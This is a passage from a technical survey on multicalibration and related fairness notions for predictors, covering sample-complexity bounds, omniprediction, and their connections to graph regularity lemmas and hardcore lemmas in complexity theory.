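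$$\Big(\log|C| + m\,\ell\,(4/\varepsilon)^{\ell-1}\Big)\cdot\frac{\log \ell}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The earlier bound, from *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022), was $\log|C| \cdot (\ell/\varepsilon)^{4\ell}$, up to factors polynomial in $\ell/\varepsilon$. The exponential term multiplies $\log|C|$ in that bound but is only added in the new one, where its exponent is also smaller.

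Dwork, Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to targeting ordinary multicalibration directly, whereas earlier algorithms typically obtained it through the strict version. A test for strict multicalibration can use a different group on each level set, so it must specify a group for every grid point. This increases the number of choices from $|C|$ to $|C|^G$, which multiplies $\log|C|$ by $G$. With three outcomes, 0-or-1 group functions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\log|C| = 1{,}000$, the bracketed term in the bound is 10,600 for ordinary multicalibration. Their corresponding figure for the strict version is about 1.6 million, or about 150 times as much.

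When the group functions take only the values 0 and 1, they also replace $\log|C|$ with the collection's VC dimension, a measure of its richness that can be much smaller. They state this theorem for strict multicalibration, but their proof uses only the tests for ordinary multicalibration.

The resources needed still grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $(4/\varepsilon)^{\ell-1}$ alone is about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$. Low-degree multicalibration avoids this growth by using less demanding tests, which multiply the group function by a product of fewer than $k$ predicted probabilities and do not single out individual level sets. When $k = 1$, the product contains no predicted probabilities, which leaves multiaccuracy. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues proved a sample bound proportional to $\ell$ for this notion, and multiplicative updates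 reduce that factor to $\log\ell$. For 1,000 outcomes, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 7.

Computing time is a separate problem, because the algorithm searches through all the tests. For any one group, the best set of triples is easy to find, since it consists of the triples that are more frequent among modelled outcomes than among real ones. But checking every group is infeasible for a collection such as all small decision trees. Dwork, Lee and colleagues therefore offer a variant that draws the set of triples at random and uses a learning algorithm for $C$ to search for a group. A random set keeps only a small part of the best set's advantage, and the sample bound rises to roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{2\ell}$ times the VC dimension.

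### One predictor for many decisions

Lenders with different costs may want to act differently on the same predictions. Let $\lambda(y, o)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the loss from taking action $y$ when the outcome is $o$. Let $y_\lambda(p_i)$ be the action with the smallest expected loss if the prediction $p_i$ were true. Each function $c$ in $C$ now serves as a decision rule, and $c(i)$ is an action. A predictor is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss $\lambda$ in a large family, choosing the actions $y_\lambda(p_i)$ does almost as well as the best decision rule in $C$ for that loss.

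Gopalan, Hu and colleagues had shown for yes-or-no outcomes that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough. Dwork, Lee and colleagues prove it for any finite number of outcomes in three lines. If the predictor is calibrated with margin $\varepsilon_1$ and multiaccurate with margin $\varepsilon_2$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{E}[\lambda(y_\lambda(p_i), o^*_i)] &\le \mathbf{E}[\lambda(y_\lambda(p_i), \tilde o_i)] + \varepsilon_1 \\
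&\le \mathbf{E}[\lambda(c(i), \tilde o_i)] + \varepsilon_1 \\
&\le \mathbf{E}[\lambda(c(i), o^*_i)] + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses calibration, since the action depends only on the prediction. The second holds because $y_\lambda(p_i)$ is the best action for modelled outcomes. The third uses multiaccuracy to replace modelled outcomes with real ones. The loss does not have to be convex, whereas the original theorem on omnipredictors required convexity.

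Some losses also depend on the individual. For example, a default costs more on a larger loan. The proof still works if the predictor is multicalibrated for the functions that supply this extra information, and multiaccurate for those functions paired with the decision rules.

The first line needs much less than full calibration. It uses one test per loss, which evaluates $\lambda(y_\lambda(p_i), o)$. For a finite list of $M$ losses, the multiplicative algorithm can run on these tests and those for the decision rules. By the count above, it needs about $\log\ell \cdot \log(M|C|)/\varepsilon^4$ samples, with no term exponential in $\ell$.

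### How much data is necessary?

These are all upper bounds, so fewer samples may be enough. For yes-or-no outcomes, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reach multicalibration error $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-3} + \varepsilon^{-2}\log|C|$ samples. No algorithm can improve on $\varepsilon^{-3}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups grows polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. The 2023 bound for two outcomes is of order $\varepsilon^{-5} + \varepsilon^{-4}\log|C|$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the leading term is a million in the 2026 bound and ten billion in the 2023 bound.

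The comparison is fair even though the error measures differ. The newer work adds up a group's absolute errors over all scores, weighted by how many people each error affects. With yes-or-no outcomes and a 0-or-1 group function, the statistical distance equals this sum for the group plus the sum for its complement. The two measures are therefore within a factor of 2 of each other if the collection contains the complements of its groups.

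Both approaches use about the same number of tests, and the logarithm of that number is roughly $\log|C| + 1/\varepsilon$. The 2023 algorithm draws a new batch of data for each of its roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so the data it needs grows as that logarithm times $1/\varepsilon^4$. The newer algorithms go through the data one individual at a time, predicting each outcome before it is revealed, which reduces the factor to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

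Learning in this way normally produces a randomised predictor, which can give two identical people different scores. Noarov and Roth show why fixing the random choices in advance does not always work. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, one certain to have the outcome and the other certain not to. The predictor gives the first type the score 2/3 with probability 2/3 and the score 1/3 otherwise. It gives the second type the score 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the score 2/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but fixing one of the two scores for each type leaves a calibration error of at least 1/6. Their algorithm keeps the predictions for frequently seen types close to the observed averages, which leaves little randomness to fix. They put the best earlier rate for deterministic predictors at about $\varepsilon^{-6}$, but the 2023 algorithm is deterministic and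 had already achieved the better rate of $\varepsilon^{-5}$.

Weaker guarantees need less data. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) settle the rate for calibrated multiaccuracy and find that randomness does help there. Omniprediction needs even less data because it can use coarser calibration tests, which only check whether scores lie above or below a threshold. The table gives the rates for yes-or-no outcomes, without logarithmic factors, when the number of groups is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the family of losses is not too complex.

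| Guarantee | Randomised predictor | Deterministic predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ |
| Omniprediction | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

The nearest result for more than two outcomes is about predicting averages of vectors. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that multicalibrated prediction of a $d$-dimensional average takes about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ samples. A distribution over $\ell$ outcomes has $\ell - 1$ free coordinates, which suggests a rate of $\varepsilon^{-(\ell+1)}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-(\ell+3)}$ in the 2023 bound. For fixed $\ell$, the error measures again agree up to a constant. It is less clear whether the lower bound also applies, because exactly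 one of the $\ell$ outcomes happens to each individual, a restriction that general vectors don't have.

### Keeping the cost polynomial in the number of outcomes

Hu and Vadhan (2025) prove in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* that, for full multicalibration, the predictor's complexity must sometimes grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. This is true even for calibrated multiaccuracy with a single, extremely simple test.

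They avoid the cost by limiting what tests can do with the prediction. Statistical distance allows a test to apply a different rule at each of the roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^\ell$ grid points, and no efficient test could store that many rules. Their *enhanced regularity and leakage-simulation lemma* therefore considers only efficient tests. Let $X$ be the individual, $Y$ the real outcome, $S(X)$ the simulated outcome, and $s(X)$ the full list of probabilities from which the simulator draws it. For any polynomial limit on the size of the tests, there is a simulator for which no test within the limit can tell

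$$(X, Y, s(X)) \quad\text{from}\quad (X, S(X), s(X))$$

by more than a small margin. The simulator's size is polynomial in the number of outcomes and in the length of $X$. The original leakage simulation lemma covered only tests that do not see $s(X)$.

Hu and Vadhan use $\ell$ for the number of bits in the outcome, so there are $2^\ell$ possible outcomes. For an eight-bit leak, which has 256 possible values, the simulator's size is polynomial in 256, whereas the earlier construction through multicalibration had 256 in the exponent. When the number of outcomes is a small constant, an efficient test can store a rule for every grid point, and the lemma gives multicalibration again. For Hu and Vadhan's own applications, it is enough to combine multiaccuracy with *weight-restricted calibration*, which checks calibration only against the functions of the prediction that the application uses.

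### When the outcome is a number

In *Beyond Bernoulli* (2022), Dwork, Kim and colleagues extend outcome indistinguishability to large and continuous sets of outcomes, such as the length of a hospital stay or a person's income. They find that it is still equivalent to multicalibration of suitable statistics, but in a subtler sense than for yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (2026) studies efficient algorithms for the same kind of goal, which is to build a model of outcomes that a given collection of tests cannot refute from the observed data.

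Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues use the variance to illustrate a difficulty with predicting statistics other than the average. Suppose half of all patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance within each half is 0, so a correct predictor of the variance predicts 0 for everyone. But the variance among all patients with that prediction is 1/4. No predictor of the variance alone can therefore be multicalibrated for both the two halves and the whole population. Predicting the average stay as well solves the problem, because the two halves then have different predictions.

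They generalise this to a sequence of $k$ statistics, each of which makes sense once the earlier ones are fixed, and show that about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for a polynomial number of groups. Predicting the average, variance and skewness of a hospital stay therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples. The error measure covers only the chosen statistics, so the guarantee is weaker than closeness of the whole distribution. However, the number of samples needed depends on the number of statistics reported, not on the number of possible lengths of stay.

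## What do the fairness notions give back to graph theory and complexity theory?

Regularity lemmas began in graph theory. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that the vertices of any large, dense graph split into a bounded number of parts between which the edges look random. In 1996 Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan proved a weaker version that needs far fewer parts. Dwork, Lee and colleagues found that Frieze and Kannan's partitions correspond to multiaccurate predictors of a graph's edges, and Szemerédi's to strictly multicalibrated ones. Ordinary multicalibration, a fairness notion between these two, led them to a new kind of graph regularity.

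### Predicting the edges of a graph

In the edge prediction problem on a graph with $n$ vertices, an individual is an ordered pair of vertices, drawn at random from all $n^2$ pairs, and the outcome is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. The groups are the rectangles $S \times T$ for all sets of vertices $S$ and $T$. A pair belongs to $S \times T$ if its first vertex is in $S$ and its second is in $T$.

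Suppose a graph's $n$ vertices form two equal halves, $A$ and $B$, and edges join every vertex in $A$ to every vertex in $B$ but no two vertices in the same half. Half of all pairs are edges, so predicting probability 1/2 for every pair is right on average. But the group $A \times A$ has $n^2/4$ pairs and no edges, so the prediction there is too high by $n^2/8$ edges, or 1,250 edges when $n = 100$. Treating $A$ and $B$ as separate parts removes the error, because the predictor can then assign probability 0 within each half and 1 between them.

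Any partition of the vertices into parts $V_1, \ldots, V_m$ gives a predictor that assigns each pair in the block $V_j \times V_k$ the probability $d_{jk}$, the share of pairs in that block that are edges. For a group $S \times T$, let $D_{jk}(S,T)$ be the error in this block, meaning the number of edges among the group's pairs in the block minus the predicted number, which is $d_{jk}$ times the number of those pairs.

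### Three kinds of regularity

Szemerédi's definition calls a block $\varepsilon$-regular if its edges are spread evenly: any sub-rectangle that takes at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the vertices on each side has an edge density within $\varepsilon$ of the whole block's. In a regular partition, the irregular blocks together contain at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs. Up to a polynomial change in $\varepsilon$, this definition and the two weaker ones are equivalent to these conditions:

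$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Frieze-Kannan:}\quad & \max_{S,T}\Big|\sum_{j,k} D_{jk}(S,T)\Big| \le \varepsilon n^2 \\
\text{intermediate:}\quad & \max_{S,T}\sum_{j,k}\big|D_{jk}(S,T)\big| \le \varepsilon n^2 \\
\text{Szemerédi:}\quad & \sum_{j,k}\max_{S,T}\big|D_{jk}(S,T)\big| \le \varepsilon n^2
\end{aligned}$$

The three conditions differ only in whether the maximum and the absolute value are taken inside or outside the sum. The Frieze-Kannan condition allows errors in different blocks to cancel. The intermediate condition prevents this but uses the same $S$ and $T$ for all blocks, while Szemerédi's condition uses the worst $S$ and $T$ for each block separately.

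The three fairness notions differ in the same way. Let $\Delta_v(c)$ be the error for group $c$ among individuals with score $v$, as a share of the whole population. Multiaccuracy bounds $\max_c |\sum_v \Delta_v(c)|$, multicalibration bounds $\max_c \sum_v |\Delta_v(c)|$, and strict multicalibration bounds $\sum_v \max_c |\Delta_v(c)|$. For graphs, blocks correspond to level sets and rectangles to groups.

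Dwork, Lee and colleagues turn this likeness into a theorem. If a partition is regular in one of the three senses, the predictor that gives each block its edge density is fair in the matching sense. Conversely, if a predictor is fair and its level sets are exactly the blocks of some vertex partition, that partition is regular in the matching sense. In both directions, the margin grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^c$ for some fixed $c$ between 0 and 1.

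They also prove that the new notion differs from both old ones. To separate it from the Frieze-Kannan notion, they start with a graph that looks random, with about half of all possible edges, and make two copies of each vertex, labelled 1 and 2. Copies with the same label get an edge if the original vertices had one, and copies with different labels get an edge if the originals had none. Each part of the partition consists of the two copies of one vertex, so two of the four pairs in every block are edges and every density is 1/2. The new graph also looks random as a whole, so the errors cancel for every $S$ and $T$, and the partition is Frieze-Kannan regular. But if $S$ and $T$ both consist of all the copies labelled 1, the rectangle contains one pair from each block. That pair has density 0 or 1 while the block has density 1/2, so the error is 1/2 in every block. The absolute values of these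 errors add up to an eighth of all pairs, so the partition is not intermediate regular.

### The price of a vertex partition

This example also shows why the theorem needs its condition on level sets. The predictor for the partition into copies gives every pair the probability 1/2, so it has a single level set. Because the graph looks random, this predictor is even strictly multicalibrated with a small error, although the partition is not intermediate regular. The predictor's fairness therefore doesn't guarantee anything about individual blocks when they all have the same score.

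For Frieze-Kannan and intermediate regularity, the number of parts needed is at most exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$, but Szemerédi regularity can require vastly more. For intermediate regularity, $4^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ parts are always enough. The procedure for finding them starts with a single part. As long as some sets $S$ and $T$ violate the condition, it splits every part by membership in $S$ and in $T$. Each round multiplies the number of parts by at most 4 and raises the average squared density of the blocks by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That average cannot exceed 1, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

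For Szemerédi regularity, each block may need its own $S$ and $T$. With $m$ parts, up to $2m$ sets may cut a single part, splitting it into as many as $4^m$ pieces. The number of parts can therefore grow exponentially in every round, which leads to a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$. A tower of five twos has almost 20,000 digits. Jacob Fox and László Miklós Lovász proved in 2017 that some graphs need a number of parts given by a tower of height proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

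The bound for intermediate regularity is 256 parts at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, but about $10^{60}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, more than the number of vertices in any real graph. Dwork, Lee and colleagues' algorithm for finding the partition tries every pattern of plus and minus signs on the blocks, so its running time is doubly exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Finding an implicit description of a Frieze-Kannan partition takes only polynomial time. Dwork, Lee and colleagues suggest that intermediate regularity may be of independent interest, but they do not apply it to a problem in graph theory.

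The tower comes from requiring a vertex partition. Strict multicalibration alone requires much less, which is consistent with the earlier result that, when there are two outcomes, rounding makes a multicalibrated predictor strictly multicalibrated with modest overhead. Rounding the predictor from an intermediate partition gives a strictly multicalibrated edge predictor without any tower. But rounding merges blocks with similar densities, so the level sets are no longer single blocks and the theorem does not turn them into a Szemerédi partition.

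Szemerédi partitions are still useful in theory. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 2006 that a graph property can be tested with a fixed number of queries about edges if and only if it is roughly equivalent to having a regular partition that fits one of finitely many templates, each of which lists the densities between the parts. Dwork and Tankala give an algorithm that finds a template for a given graph while protecting the privacy of every vertex. It samples some vertices, scores each template by how many edges between the sampled vertices would have to change to fit it, and draws a template at random, favouring those that need few changes. The sample size does not depend on the size of the graph.

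### Inputs on which every small circuit fails

The fairness notions also strengthen a classic theorem about functions that are hard to compute. Suppose every small circuit gets a yes-or-no function $g$ wrong on at least 10% of inputs. In his *hardcore lemma* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo proved that there is one fixed set of inputs on which all these circuits do little better than guessing, even though different circuits could fail on different inputs.

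More precisely, let $C$ be a family of yes-or-no functions, and suppose that every function built from at most $q$ calls to members of $C$ differs from $g$ on at least a share $\delta$ of inputs. Then there is a *hardcore set* of inputs on which no member of $C$ agrees with $g$ on more than a share $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of the set. Impagliazzo's set contains a share $\delta$ of all inputs, and Thomas Holenstein improved this to $2\delta$ in 2005. No larger share is possible in general, since being wrong on half of a set of share $2\delta$ already gives an overall error of $\delta$.

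Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan derived the lemma in 2009 from what is now called multiaccuracy. Treat each input $x$ as an individual with outcome $g(x)$, and let $p$ be a multiaccurate predictor. Now draw inputs with weight $|g(x) - p(x)|$, so that the inputs with the worst predictions count most. Because

$$|g(x) - p(x)|\,(2g(x) - 1) = g(x) - p(x),$$

the correlation between $g$ and a member of $C$ under these weights equals its multiaccuracy error divided by the average weight. Multiaccuracy therefore makes $g$ look random to all of $C$ at once. The average weight is the error rate of someone who guesses $g(x)$ by drawing from $p(x)$. A simple threshold on $p$ does at least as well, so the average weight is at least $\delta$. A standard random selection then turns the weights into a set. This gives a share of $\delta$, half of the optimum.

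### A hardcore lemma for probabilities

Dwork, Lee and colleagues use multicalibration to prove a version for functions $p^*$ that take any value between 0 and 1, such as the true probability of an outcome. Here hardness means that no simple function comes close to $p^*$. The hypothesis is that every function built from a number of calls to $C$ of order $\alpha^{-6}\gamma^{-4}$ has a mean squared error above $\alpha$. If so, and if $\gamma \le 1/3$, there is a set $S$ with more than a share $\alpha^2\gamma/4$ of the population such that every $c$ in $C$ satisfies

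$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, p^* \mid S) < \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(p^* \mid S).$$

On this set, $p^*$ varies, but no function in $C$ has strong positive covariance with it. If $C$ contains $1 - c$ for each $c$ in $C$, the bound also rules out strong negative covariance.

The proof builds a simple multicalibrated predictor and divides the population into slices within which its predictions are nearly equal. If $\alpha = \gamma = 0.1$, the slices have width $\alpha\gamma/8 = 0.00125$, so there are about 800 of them. The predictor is simple, so by hypothesis its mean squared error is above 0.1. Its predictions barely vary within a slice and have the right average there, so nearly all of this error comes from variation in $p^*$ within slices. The variance of $p^*$ in any slice is at most 1/4, so the slices with substantial variance together hold at least a fifth of the population. At least one of them therefore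 holds $0.2/800$, or 1 in 4,000, of the population or more. If some $c$ had a large covariance with $p^*$ on that slice, a test could use it to tell real from modelled outcomes, which multicalibration rules out.

With fine-grained functions $c$, the predictor would again have to be almost perfect, so Dwork, Lee and colleagues give the test only a random bit that is 1 with probability $c(i)$.

The guaranteed set is small. The hypothesis is also strong, since at these values it covers functions built from about $10^{10}$ calls to $C$, up to a constant factor. But the hard set is a slice of a simple predictor, so a simple circuit can recognise its members. The weights in the 2009 proof, by contrast, depend on $g$, which is hard to compute.

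### A hardcore set in every level set

In concurrent work, Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan went further for yes-or-no functions by dropping the assumption that the function is hard. For any such function $g$, a multicalibrated predictor with about $1/\varepsilon$ level sets gives a hardcore set inside each level set that is not too small. If $g$ takes its rarer value on a fraction $b$ of a level set, the hardcore set makes up a fraction $2b$ of that level set.

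For example, suppose a level set has 1,000 inputs and $g$ is 1 on 100 of them. By multicalibration, no member of $C$ can distinguish those 100 inputs from the others, but always answering 0 is still right 90% of the time. Combining the 100 inputs with 100 randomly chosen inputs where $g$ is 0 removes that advantage, and the resulting 200 inputs form the hardcore set. If $g$ is easy to compute, it may be almost constant on each level set, which makes the hardcore sets almost empty.

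Adding the hardness assumption back gives the original lemma with the optimal share. A simple circuit can find an input's level set and output the more common value of $g$ there. Its error rate is the average of $b$ over the level sets, so if $g$ is $\delta$-hard, this average is at least $\delta$. The local hardcore sets then contain at least a $2\delta$ share of all inputs. Omer Reingold, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a lemma with partitions in 2008, but the complexity of their partition was exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. Multicalibration algorithms make it polynomial because they merge small pieces as well as split large ones.

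Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan treat two other theorems in the same way. The *dense model theorem* comes from number theory, where Ben Green and Terence Tao used it to prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions. If a set $S$ is a dense part of a set that looks random, the theorem guarantees that some truly dense set looks just like $S$ to a given family of tests. The new version applies to any two disjoint sets $S$ and $V$, with no assumption about density. It divides their union into simple pieces such that, within each large enough piece, the tests can barely distinguish the members of $S$ from those of $V$. The proof uses a predictor of which of the two sets an element belongs to. Multicalibration ensures that, given the prediction, the tests provide almost no further information about membership.

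The other theorem concerns *pseudo-entropy*, the randomness that a value appears to have to an observer with limited computing power. In the original theorem, if a value $B$ is hard to predict from $X$, then it looks to efficient tests as though it had real randomness given $X$. The new version drops the assumption that $B$ is hard to predict. It divides the values of $X$ into simple pieces, and on each large enough piece $B$ looks as random to someone who sees $X$ as to someone who does not. However, for inputs of $n$ bits, $B$ can be only on the order of $\log\log n$ bits long, compared with $\log n$ in the original theorem, because the complexity of multicalibration grows doubly exponentially with the length of $B$. Hu and Vadhan later avoided this growth by using a weaker form of calibration.

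### When calibrated multiaccuracy is enough

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues show that the optimal share $2\delta$ does not need multicalibration. They use a predictor that is calibrated over the whole population and satisfies a weighted form of multiaccuracy, and they change the 2009 weights to

$$\frac{|g(x) - p(x)|}{\max(p(x),\, 1 - p(x))}.$$

The table compares the total weight that the two formulas give to a calibrated level set of 1,000 inputs.

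| Score | Inputs with $g = 1$ | Inputs with $g = 0$ | Total weight, 2009 | Total weight, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 180 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In each case, half the weight is on inputs with $g = 1$ and half on inputs with $g = 0$. The new formula gives full weight to inputs with the rarer value, so the gain is largest where $g$ is hardest to predict. Calibration makes the total weight on each level set twice the number of inputs with the rarer value, and the argument about the simple circuit then gives $2\delta$. Weighted multiaccuracy, which multiplies each error by $1/\max(p, 1-p)$, ensures that no member of $C$ can predict $g$ under the new weights. Pranay Tankala independently observed that conditions weaker than multicalibration are enough for the optimal share.

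The lemma assumes that $g$ is hard for functions built from $q$ calls to $C$, so a smaller $q$ means a weaker assumption. With calibration and weighted multiaccuracy, $q$ is of order $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$, as in the 2009 proof. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues give $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^6)$ for the proof through multicalibration and note that the smaller count in the 2024 paper appears to be wrong. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, these are $10^4$ and $10^{18}$ calls.

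They also repair a step in the 2024 proof. That proof combined the local hardcore distributions by picking a level set with probability proportional to its size, then drawing an input from that level set's hardcore distribution. If $g$ is nearly constant on a large level set, this puts so much probability on a few inputs that the combined distribution can be too concentrated. The new weights avoid this, as does taking the union of hardcore sets.

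Calibration makes a similar difference in learning. Suppose some yes-or-no rule in $C$ predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time. Multiaccuracy alone guarantees only that the predictor's modelled outcomes are right 80% of the time. If the best rule is right 75% of the time, the modelled and true outcomes can each differ from the rule on a different quarter of the population, and so disagree with each other on half of it. For this case, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues construct a multiaccurate predictor whose scores contain no information about the outcome. If the predictor is also calibrated, choosing the more likely outcome at each score is about as accurate as the best rule in $C$.

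Dwork and Tankala point out that calibrated multiaccuracy has also replaced multicalibration in omniprediction, in results on pseudo-entropy and in their own work on distinguishing distributions. These uses all need a guarantee only for the population as a whole. Multicalibration still matters when the guarantee has to hold on each level set separately, and Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues think the local hardcore sets need its full strength.

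The earlier example of town and country borrowers shows a limit of the less demanding method. The scores in that example, 0.4 and 0.6, are calibrated and satisfy both ordinary and weighted multiaccuracy for the two groups. Under the new weights, the rule "town borrowers repay, country borrowers do not" is right exactly half of the time overall, but about 60% of the time among people with score 0.4 and about 40% among those with score 0.6. The weights therefore give a hardcore distribution for the whole population but not for either level set. Other weights would work in this small case, so the example does not prove that local hardcore sets always require multicalibration.
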